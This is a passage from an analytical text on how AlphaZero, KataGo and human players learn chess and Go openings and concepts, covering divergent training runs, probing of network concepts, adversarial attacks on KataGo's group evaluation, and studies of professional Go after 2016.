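The researchers describe these as two different paths to mastery, though they say the reason for the difference is unclear. Much of it may come from the starting points. An untrained network gives every move about the same probability, which is the highest entropy possible, so AlphaZero's entropy could only fall. The human figure began close to zero and had little room to fall. The two records also begin at different stages of learning. AlphaZero's includes its beginner games, while the human one starts with fairly skilled players, and much of the early history of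 chess went unrecorded. People may well have tried many first moves before settling on e4.

The final levels are also hard to compare, because AlphaZero's training adds variety. Random noise has a weight of one quarter in the prior. For the first 30 turns of a game, the program also picks its moves at random, favouring those with more visits. The network learns from these games, so its prior gives some probability to every first move, even the poor ones.

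To estimate roughly how large the effect of the noise could be, suppose a network gives all its probability to one first move, and the search visits moves exactly in proportion to the noisy prior. On average, the training target then gives about 76% to that move and 1.25% to each of the other 19. This distribution has an entropy of 1.8 bits, almost as high as that of modern grandmasters' choices. This is an extreme case, since a real search gives bad moves fewer visits than the noise alone would.

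### Four answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is a test of whether separate runs agree on one move. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, White's bishop attacks the knight that protects Black's e5 pawn. Black's main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop, and 3...Nf6, the *Berlin defence*, which attacks White's pawn on e4. Many players today consider the two replies equally good.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports the prior for this position in four runs, the three above and one more, each after a million training steps:

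| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6, each with more than 85% of the prior. All four used the same rules, network design and training method. Anyone who had seen only run 2 might have concluded that perfect chess requires the Berlin, but run 1 settled on 3...a6.

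The split probably comes from feedback in the self-play loop. Suppose the two moves lead to almost the same expected score. Early in training the network's estimates contain errors, and in one run these happen to favour the Berlin slightly. The search then visits the Berlin more often, and the network learns to give it a higher prior, which leads to still more visits in the next search. The program also plays more games with the Berlin and fewer with 3...a6, so it gets better at handling the Berlin positions, which can raise the move's estimated value further. The training objective does not reward keeping a second good move available, so a tiny initial difference can grow into a preference of more than ten to one. The researchers did not test this mechanism directly, but they found that the preference forms quickly and early in training.

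As in Go, a strong preference within one run is therefore weak evidence of how much better the chosen move is. According to Illescas, the original 2017 program chose the Berlin when it was free to pick its own defence against Stockfish. But 3...a6, the alternative it had passed over, was clearly playable. When Silver and colleagues made the program start from that move, it won six games as Black, drew 44 and lost none.

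The researchers take the split as support for the human view that neither reply has a definite advantage. That is reasonable, but the split alone doesn't rule out a small difference, since a run could get stuck on a slightly worse move. A more direct test would be to have the networks that prefer each reply play many games from both positions, then compare the scores.

Four runs are also too few to estimate how often each choice occurs. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers writes that half of the versions strongly prefer one move and half the other, which is true of these four. But if 80% of all runs would choose the Berlin, a sample of four would still split evenly about 15% of the time. The researchers also picked this position because people consider the two replies equivalent. They report many other unstable preferences but describe only this one in detail.

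The four runs also help interpret the first-move entropies. Counting only the two main replies, each run has between 1.1 and 1.3 effective variants. Averaging the four priors gives the Berlin 49% and 3...a6 45%, or 2.0 effective variants. So a group can look varied even when each member nearly always plays its own usual move. Human first-move entropy also pools many players, so it doesn't show how much any one of them varied.

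The same data suggest that training noise explains only part of AlphaZero's variety on the first move. The noise also applies on Black's third turn, yet all moves there except 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 together get only 5% to 7% of the prior. Noise may matter somewhat more on the first move, where a poor choice usually does less harm and the search is less likely to reject it. Still, AlphaZero probably rates several of White's first moves as nearly equal.

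### How people came to accept the Berlin

For many years, players considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black than 3...a6 and, according to Doggers, somewhat passive. The Berlin became popular at the top level only after Vladimir Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match.

One objection to the Berlin was that in its best-known line the players exchange queens early and Black loses the right to castle. Castling moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts that rook on the king's other side, which usually makes the king safer and brings the rook into play. Kramnik recalls in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that engines of the 1990s put White ahead by about a pawn (+1) in this line. He thought Black's only real problems were the lost right to castle and the difficulty of connecting the rooks, and that the opening was a good choice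 against Kasparov's style. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal.

Here Kramnik corrected the engines of the time, which used handwritten evaluations, and the evaluations of self-taught engines later matched his judgment. This is his own account of his preparation, and he is a co-author of both AlphaZero studies, but he can't have learned the idea from AlphaZero because the match took place 17 years before it.

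Some runs of AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin much faster than human players did. In one, the preference formed after about 100,000 of the million training steps. Unlike human players, the program didn't have to overcome the Berlin's reputation for passivity or give up an older theory of 3...a6. Two of the four runs stayed with 3...a6, the move human players had preferred all along, so the results don't show that people were slow to find the one correct answer.

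Even when AlphaZero agreed with Kramnik on the third move, the games could continue differently. The network in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* put unusually high probability on one long Berlin sequence. White retreats the bishop to f1 on move 7 and Black castles on move 8, so the queenless endgame that Kramnik had prepared never arises. Human players already knew this sequence as a reliable way for Black to equalise.

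### Chess without castling

Retraining an engine under slightly different rules can show which of its preferences depend on a particular rule. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* does this for nine variants of chess. In one, which Kramnik has promoted, neither side may ever castle. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant for a million steps with the same settings.

Under standard rules, AlphaZero strongly preferred to answer e4 with the Berlin Defence. White's main reply to the Berlin is to castle on move 4, which is impossible in the no-castling variant. Castling also matters in most other lines of the Ruy Lopez. Without castling, AlphaZero had no comparably strong preference for any defence to e4.

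To measure this, the researchers calculated the effective number of sequences in the network's prior over the 20 turns after White's first move:

| Rules | After 1.e4 | After 1.Nf3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 20 billion | 6,750 billion |
| No castling | 810 billion | 2,160 billion |

In standard chess, Nf3 leaves about 340 times as many plausible sequences as e4, in large part because so many e4 games go into the Berlin, which leaves few plausible continuations. Banning castling removed that dominant reply to e4 and shrank the gap to less than three to one. The number of sequences after e4 grew 40-fold, while the number after Nf3 fell by two thirds. Across all first moves, the total fell from 2.6 trillion to 1.0 trillion, so play outside e4 became somewhat narrower overall.

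The researchers offer two explanations for the wider choice after e4. Black may have more good defences without castling, or may no longer have a defence that fully neutralises White's first-move advantage. White's overall results fit the second explanation slightly better, because White scored 53.3% without castling and 51.8% under standard rules in 10,000 quick games per variant. But these scores cover all openings and don't isolate White's results after e4.

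Another reason not to attribute the whole change to the rule is that the comparison uses only one network for each set of rules. The Ruy Lopez runs show that two networks trained on the same rules can differ completely in their choice of Black's third move. A standard network that preferred 3...a6 might also have had a wider range of sequences after e4. The rule certainly removed the castling line from the Berlin, because it made the line's key move illegal. The researchers would need several runs of each version to find out how much of the forty-fold increase is also due to the rule.

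Another variant bans castling only for the first ten moves. Kramnik observed that AlphaZero's preferred lines in this variant all involved castling later, which led to slower, more closed positions. In one example, Black castles at the first opportunity, on move 11, and White castles on the next move. The exact opening moves changed with the rule, but a more general description, "castle when you can", still fit AlphaZero's play. The relative values of the pieces, estimated from AlphaZero's games, are more general still, and they hardly changed even when the rules banned castling completely.

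Other single rule changes also shift AlphaZero's preferences for the first move. When pawns can advance only one square at a time, it puts 60% of its prior on d3, e3, c3 and h3, which together get 13% in standard chess. When pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, it puts 66% on d4, up from 38% in standard chess. Much of what looks like general opening wisdom therefore depends on the particular rules of standard chess.

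### What recurs from run to run

The broad course of learning is more stable than the choice of defence. AlphaZero first learns roughly what the pieces are worth, between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Standard openings follow between about 25,000 and 60,000. It adopts e4 as a sensible first move over a span of about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training, and takes up d4 at around the same time. After 1.e4 e5, it briefly considers both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then settles on 2.Nf3, the standard human choice.

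Black's replies to e4 show a similar pattern. An untrained network gives 20% of its prior to ...c5, ...c6, ...e5 and ...e6, as expected for four of 20 possible moves. By about 60,000 steps, their share has grown to 80%. These moves begin the Sicilian, the Caro-Kann, the open games (including the Ruy Lopez) and the French, all major human defences. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives further examples of such rapid discovery across several seeds. AlphaZero's main defences closely match those of human theory, but how often it plays each one does not. The 2017 program, for example, rarely chose the Sicilian.

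A late preference for d4 as White's first move also appears more than once. Illescas found that queen's pawn openings became more common throughout the 2017 run, and the prior in the later study shifts markedly towards d4 near the end of training. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because the training games are quick and contain deliberate randomness. A preference for d4, like one for the Berlin, could also come from a very small difference in expected score. But the preference for d4, unlike the one for the Berlin, doesn't seem to reverse from one run to the next.

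Nenad Tomašev, a co-author of both studies, told Doggers that he wanted to know whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. He said that AlphaZero's training runs agree to some extent, but sometimes differ in the details of their progress and can end up with different openings. His question about human history is hard to answer from these runs, because they all use the same kind of network and search and differ only in their random starting conditions. The researchers did not examine weaker training settings, and they expect that even the timing of standard openings would change if the self-play games used updated networks more or less often.

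## Which human concepts the engines share and which they lack

Chess and Go players explain their moves with concepts such as king safety or the life and death of a group. Two players can share a concept and still choose different openings, so comparing concepts is coarser than comparing moves. It is also harder, because a game record contains the moves but not the reasons for them. Researchers have therefore looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any concept it shares with people is one it discovered independently. For Go engines, the best evidence comes from positions where the engine loses because it lacks a concept.

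### Reading a concept from the network

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in 20 successive blocks, each of which puts out 16,384 numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a formula that estimates a human concept from the activations of one block:

*g*(**z**) = **w**ᵀ**z** + *b*

The probe multiplies each activation in **z** by a weight in **w**, adds up the results and then adds a constant *b*. For a yes-or-no concept, it converts the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on positions where they know the right answer, leave the network unchanged, and test the probe on new positions. They keep the formula simple because a more powerful probe might compute the concept from where the pieces stand, while a weighted sum is likely to succeed only if the network has already computed most of what is needed to identify the concept.

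*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* applies this method to positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts include parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as material (the pieces each side has left), mobility and king safety. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Each "human concept" in this study is therefore a formula that programmers wrote to approximate an idea, and the formula for king safety may differ from a grandmaster's sense of it.

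Each probe had three controls. A probe on the network's input shows how much of the concept is obvious from the raw position. A probe on an untrained network shows how much comes from the network's structure alone. A probe trained to predict random numbers should fail, and it did.

Most probes are scored by *r*², which is 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, *r*² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. That is high for a complex quantity, but an *r*² of 0.75 still leaves typical errors half as large as the spread of the scores, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks ahead to some extent even without the search.

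Concepts about pawns scored lowest, a few of them close to zero, but AlphaZero may still have them. The fitting procedure favours probes that use few activations, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* suggests that this may penalise pawn concepts more, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

### The order of learning

A network can contain a concept without using it to judge positions. To see which concepts matter for AlphaZero's evaluation, the researchers fitted a second formula, which predicts the network's value *v* from the concepts alone:

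*v̂* = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + *b*)

The list **c** holds the concept scores for a position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. A concept with a large weight helps to predict AlphaZero's evaluation.

Material and space were the first concepts with a detectable weight in AlphaZero, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after 8,000 steps and gained substantial weight from about step 32,000, around the time AlphaZero began to adopt standard openings.

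The researchers used the same method to estimate the piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluation. They replaced the concepts with the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, then divided each weight by the weight for a pawn. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero's implied figures approached these values after about 128,000 steps, averaged over three training runs. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game, never for capturing a piece, so it learned the values from how the pieces affect winning. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* found that piece values also change with the rules in different chess variants.

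Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and described a similar order of learning. The version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. The 32,000-step version misjudged attacks on the king when it played the version at 64,000. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was better at judging which attacks would work, and could accept sacrificed material and defend.

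Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or the game within a few moves, before long-term positional play. The researchers tested this by playing successive versions from ten tactical and ten positional openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. This is weak support for Kramnik's idea, because the differences are small and positional skill should have started to catch up in the second period if it came later.

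AlphaZero's version of a concept can also differ from Stockfish's. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score, which adjusts piece values to the position, became harder to read from the network's later blocks. Stockfish also scores "imbalance", which concerns the combination of pieces each side has. Probes could read this score from the early blocks but not from the last one, and it added almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's value.

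Some disagreements come from how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation. In all 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out the captures first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest.

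### Concepts and their correlates

A successful probe may have detected something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. If a network registered only whether the king had castled, a probe for king safety could still score well, because castled kings are usually safer. Testing on new positions wouldn't reveal the mistake if castling and safety went together there too. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges this problem and explains why it is hard to isolate a concept by changing it alone. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once.

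In an experiment reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues pushed the network's activations in the direction that represented a known strategic theme, and the network then solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was largest for the directions that best identified the theme in new positions. This is evidence that the network uses those directions to choose moves. However, the puzzles covered standard strategic themes, so the result doesn't settle whether the probes for king safety or mobility found the concepts themselves.

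### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probes can only find concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the final version of the same study, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Their method had four steps:

1. **Choosing positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates two such strong versions is likely to be subtle.
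2. **Extracting a vector.** In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a vector **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*. Here **z**ₜ⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and **z**ₜ⁻ for those along a worse one. The vector thus represents something that the preferred line has more of. Reversing the inequality covers plans that avoid something.
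3. **Testing teachability.** They collected other positions where the same inequalities held. A weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained on some of them and took a test on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Testing novelty.** They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games, and extracted the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

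About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. "Novel" has a narrow meaning in this procedure, because it depends on how one network represents two samples of games. People may know an idea but seldom play it, or know its parts without combining them in the same way.

The researchers then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the 2023 version). The grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

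| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but with so few puzzles, a slightly easier second set could account for much of the change. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if the 13 concepts are treated as independent, the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.3, which makes the gain less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

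The study also had no control group of grandmasters. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players, who routinely search for non-obvious ideas, are less susceptible to it.

The student networks had a control group, which trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on positions illustrating a concept learned more than the control group, but they also improved more on unrelated positions, so some of the benefit was general. To measure the general benefit for people, a second group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then take the same final test.

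It is also unclear whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts. In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. Human players already know the idea of provoking a weakness. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, argues that the grandmasters may have missed such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

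In other puzzles, grandmasters and AlphaZero had different priorities. One concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first puzzle but rejected it in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. The grandmaster understood both material and space but weighed them differently from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest that people follow rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, even in positions where AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces.

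### The groups that Go engines misjudge

Go engines can also lack a concept that people have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won by exploiting an error in how KataGo evaluates large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole group.

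The attacking program is a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it because they avoid the mistake that KataGo makes. Yet the program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so a single rating scale can't rank amateurs, the program and KataGo. If KataGo scored an amateur's moves in one of these positions, it could count a necessary defence as a wasted move.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games. Search is measured in visits, each of which is one simulated line of play. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

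A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other engines in the same way, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo or to one memorised sequence of moves.

KataGo's developers tried to fix it from December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired engine, and it began winning again with a variation of the same strategy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs, training a new attacker against the repaired engine each time.

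| Repair | Engine | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, for longer | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with further positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Modified KataGo | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | New engine | 65,536 | 78% |

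These rates can't be used to rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the engines different amounts of search. But none of the repairs stopped the attacks. The nine-round version offered some protection, since a separately trained attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the results may not apply to the networks of 2026.

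KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learns a local method for checking whether a group is safe, and that this method fails when the group forms a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained an engine with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The engine reached roughly the level of top professionals but had the same weakness, so the local network can't be the only cause. Tseng's team suspects self-play, because an engine whose opponents share its misjudgement rarely faces moves that exploit it.

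The repairs also show how narrowly the engines learned. The new attacks used rings of different sizes and shapes, or different surrounding stones. People find these variations about equally easy to handle and can readily explain the defence to a novice. Engines that learned to handle one variation gained little protection against the next.

KataGo therefore has a substitute for the human concept of a safe group that matches it in ordinary games but fails in positions that rarely arise in self-play. A linear probe fitted and tested on ordinary games could easily miss the difference and would still score well, because the substitute and the human concept would nearly always agree there.

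### Same concepts, different moves

Two players can share concepts and still choose different strategies. In three training runs, for example, AlphaZero's piece values approached the textbook ones, and a second run developed the other concepts much as the first did. Yet the runs split between two replies to the Ruy Lopez.

Players with the same concepts may also have different aims. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and gains nothing from winning quickly. People have limited time and energy, and their opponents make mistakes. A grandmaster who is ahead may sensibly simplify the game to reduce the risk of an error, even if a more complicated move is slightly better against perfect play. In a drawn position, the same player may complicate the game and hope the opponent makes a mistake.

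Similar moves also don't guarantee similar concepts, since KataGo can handle ordinary groups of stones as well as any professional and still misjudge a group that forms a ring. The chess studies don't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts are human, because the researchers started from a list of human concepts. When they looked for patterns without that list, most of what they found in the network's later blocks remained unexplained.

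The concepts that AlphaZero most clearly shares with people are useful in almost every game of chess. An extra rook usually helps a player win, whatever the opening, so both human play and self-play provide constant evidence of its value. Self-play provides much less evidence about large rings of stones in Go, which matter only when an opponent knows how to use them.

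## How professional Go changed after 2016

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol showed professional Go players that they could learn from engines, but DeepMind did not make the program available. Professionals got their first strong engine to study with in February 2017, when Leela, a forerunner of Leela Zero, was released publicly. Comparing professional games from before and after that date shows which ideas players adopted from engines.

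Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much professional Go changed. One finds that professionals abandoned their most popular corner sequences within a few years, while the other finds only a brief disturbance in how they begin the game.

### Corner sequences and first moves

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied joseki in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner and found 80,952 of them in 52,507 games. The five patterns that professionals had played most before 2017 quickly fell out of use. Four of the five most common patterns afterwards had previously been rare. The most popular of these went from almost 0% of play to 18.7%.

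For about 15 years, the four most common patterns had together made up only 8–13% of play. Their share then rose to 37%. Choi's team also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squared share of each pattern:

HHI = Σ *pᵢ*²

The index is 1 if everyone plays the same pattern and close to 0 if play is spread over very many. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of variants, so professionals went from the equivalent of 200 equally common patterns to the equivalent of 20. (This version gives popular patterns more weight than the entropy-based one and usually produces a lower number.)

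Much of the increase comes from a single pattern. Its 18.7% share adds 0.187² ≈ 0.035 to the index, about 70% of the new total if both figures peaked in the same year. Without that pattern, the effective number for the remaining play would be around 45, so professionals' other choices narrowed too.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes openings much more coarsely, by Black's first move and White's reply. There are 16,902 possible pairs, counting rotated and mirrored boards as the same. Only 256 of them appear in the sample of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024, and eight pairs account for 90% of the games.

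The variety of these pairs was lowest in 2012, before strong engines existed, and rose moderately when they arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change then returned to its earlier level. This upheaval was small compared with older ones. In the early 1930s, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically new openings, most of which disappeared after the Second World War. The effective number of pairs peaked at 25.7 in the decades before 1945, compared with 11.1 for the whole sample.

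| | Choi and colleagues | Beheim |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of comparison | First eight moves in a corner | First two moves of the game |
| Years | 2003–2021 | 1600–2024 |
| Diversity after engines arrived | Fell from about 200 effective patterns to about 20 | Rose moderately from its 2012 low |
| Popular choices | Old top five fell out of use | Main families of openings survived |

Both results can be right, because the first two moves usually just claim two corners, and the joseki comes later. In terms of entropy, the variety of the two choices together is

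*H*(opening, joseki) = *H*(opening) + *H*(joseki | opening)

where the last term is the average variety of joseki once the opening is known. Because entropies add, effective numbers multiply. Suppose professionals use six equally common openings, each with 40 equally common joseki, which makes 240 combinations. If they switch to eight openings with five joseki each, the total falls to 40, even though the first two moves have become more varied.

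Beheim's own data include such a case. Games in which the players take 4-4 points in neighbouring corners branched into many more continuations between 1992 and 2015. After AlphaGo, players still used the opening, but the number of continuations fell.

Eight moves can also be too few to tell sequences apart. The count includes the original 4-4 stone, so it covers only the first seven moves of the early 3-3 invasion. The textbook version and the shorter one that Master introduced differ after the eighth move, so both count as the same pattern.

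### Does a small change mean that humans and engines agree?

Beheim interprets the modest disruption as convergence between humans and AI. Self-taught engines learned independently of people, so if their play barely changed how people open, people must already have found much of what the engines found. He adds that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, though not necessarily to players in 2016. On this view, professionals reached the modern openings during the twentieth century, before engines did.

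His measure of change gives this argument less support than it seems to. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical. Beheim uses it to compare each period's openings with the previous period's.

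The fall in divergence after 2018 shows that openings stopped changing unusually fast, but it doesn't show that the old ones returned, because divergence measures change from one year to the next. If 80% of players use opening A and 20% use opening B, and the shares swap permanently, the divergence is 0.28 bits in the year of the swap and 0 in every later year. Testing whether the old openings returned would require comparing each recent year with a fixed baseline, such as 2010 to 2015.

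Other evidence in the same study better supports the claim that the main families of openings survived. Beheim drew trees of the most common sequences over the first seven moves and found no major new families after AlphaGo. He also mapped games by how many edits it takes to turn one game's first 50 moves into another's, and found no new clusters. But the clusters mostly reflect the first three moves, so a new joseki within an existing opening could easily appear without forming a new cluster.

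The sample also excludes 828 games that involved engines, which makes sense in a study of human play but leaves no engine openings to compare with the human ones. Beheim has to infer which openings the engines rate highest from how players reacted to the engines. A weak reaction could mean that the engines gave their highest ratings to the openings people already played, that they rated several openings as nearly equal and so gave nobody a reason to switch, or that players ignored the advice.

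The joseki study makes the last explanation unlikely, since professionals were dropping their favourite corner sequences in the same years. Together, the two studies suggest that engines did not rate the usual first two moves as serious mistakes. This is weaker than convergence, because an engine can rate an opening as good and still rarely play it. Leela Zero's training games provide some evidence that an engine also chose a usual human opening. Its most common corner patterns came from invasions of a 4-4 stone, so it must often have opened on the 4-4 point, as professionals did before they had engines.

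### Learning from the engines or copying them

The old joseki disappeared quickly, but that doesn't prove they were bad. Professionals had dropped moves before because a single authority criticised them. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a White reply that had become popular and had a respectable win rate. According to Beheim, the reply disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards.

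Choi and colleagues report that the new patterns are better balanced, meaning the winning probability changes less from move to move. This finding is partly circular if an engine supplies the probabilities, because professionals used engines to choose the patterns.

The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten had made up 4.02% and 2.48%. Choi's team attributes the gap to skill, because an engine shows which move is better but not why, and a stronger player is more likely to work out the reason and handle what follows. The top players may also have studied with engines more, or met opponents who were better at punishing an outdated joseki.

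Professionals also spent less time on the standard opening patterns during games and more on the later stages, where preparation is less useful. This suggests that they had memorised the patterns, though they may also have understood them.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether professionals were only copying engines. The study used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games between 1950 and 2021, with 10,000 simulations per decision. It defined a move's quality as 100% minus the win rate the move gives up, by KataGo's estimate, compared with KataGo's own best move. Quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

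About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's first choice. These have no loss by definition, so the average loss depends on the other 60%:

average loss = (share of moves that differ) × (average loss on those moves)

Players can therefore improve by matching the engine more often or by losing less when they differ from it. When Shin's team excluded the matching moves, the quality of the rest still rose by a similar amount, so at least part of the improvement came from moves that were not KataGo's first choice. The 60% is a share of moves, not of the improvement, and the study doesn't calculate how much of the total improvement came from moves that differed from KataGo's first choice.

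Some of the moves that differed from the engine's choice may still have been copied. A professional might have learned the engine's second choice, or a move that Leela Zero preferred and KataGo ranked lower. But other tests also suggest that professionals learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions, rather than only memorising moves. The quality of moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21. Quality also improved on the move right after an opponent departed from the engine's choice, where a memorised line would no longer apply.

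The same study finds that play became more original. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not in the historical record. After 2016, this move came earlier than the previous trend predicted. This shift remained when they added 600,000 engine moves to the record, dated just before superhuman engines arrived, so that copied engine sequences would not count as new.

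Novel moves also got better. Before 2016, the average novel move scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

The study's title credits novelty with improving human decisions, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Each game has only one novel move among as many as 60. If those moves improved by 1.11 points and the rest by 0.60, the novel moves account for about 3% of the total gain. Novelty may have helped more by leading to positions that professionals then played better, but the analysis doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

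Novelty could increase while joseki diversity fell sharply because the two measure different things. If everyone adopts the same new corner pattern, their games become less varied but also depart from the historical record. Even a small set of patterns allows many new games, since 20 options in each of four corners give 160,000 combinations.

### Strategic tension

Strategic tension is a score for how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. It does not measure which opening a player chooses. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* calculates it from a network whose nodes are connected groups of stones and contested zones, which are empty areas where KataGo's forecast of the eventual owner is uncertain.

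To find the links, the researchers repeatedly add a stone for the player to move on a random empty point and record how KataGo's forecasts change. The strength of the link between nodes *i* and *j* is

*w*(*i*, *j*) = e^(−*d*/*L*₀) × |average of Δ*ᵢ*Δ*ⱼ*| × √(*EᵢEⱼ*) / 19

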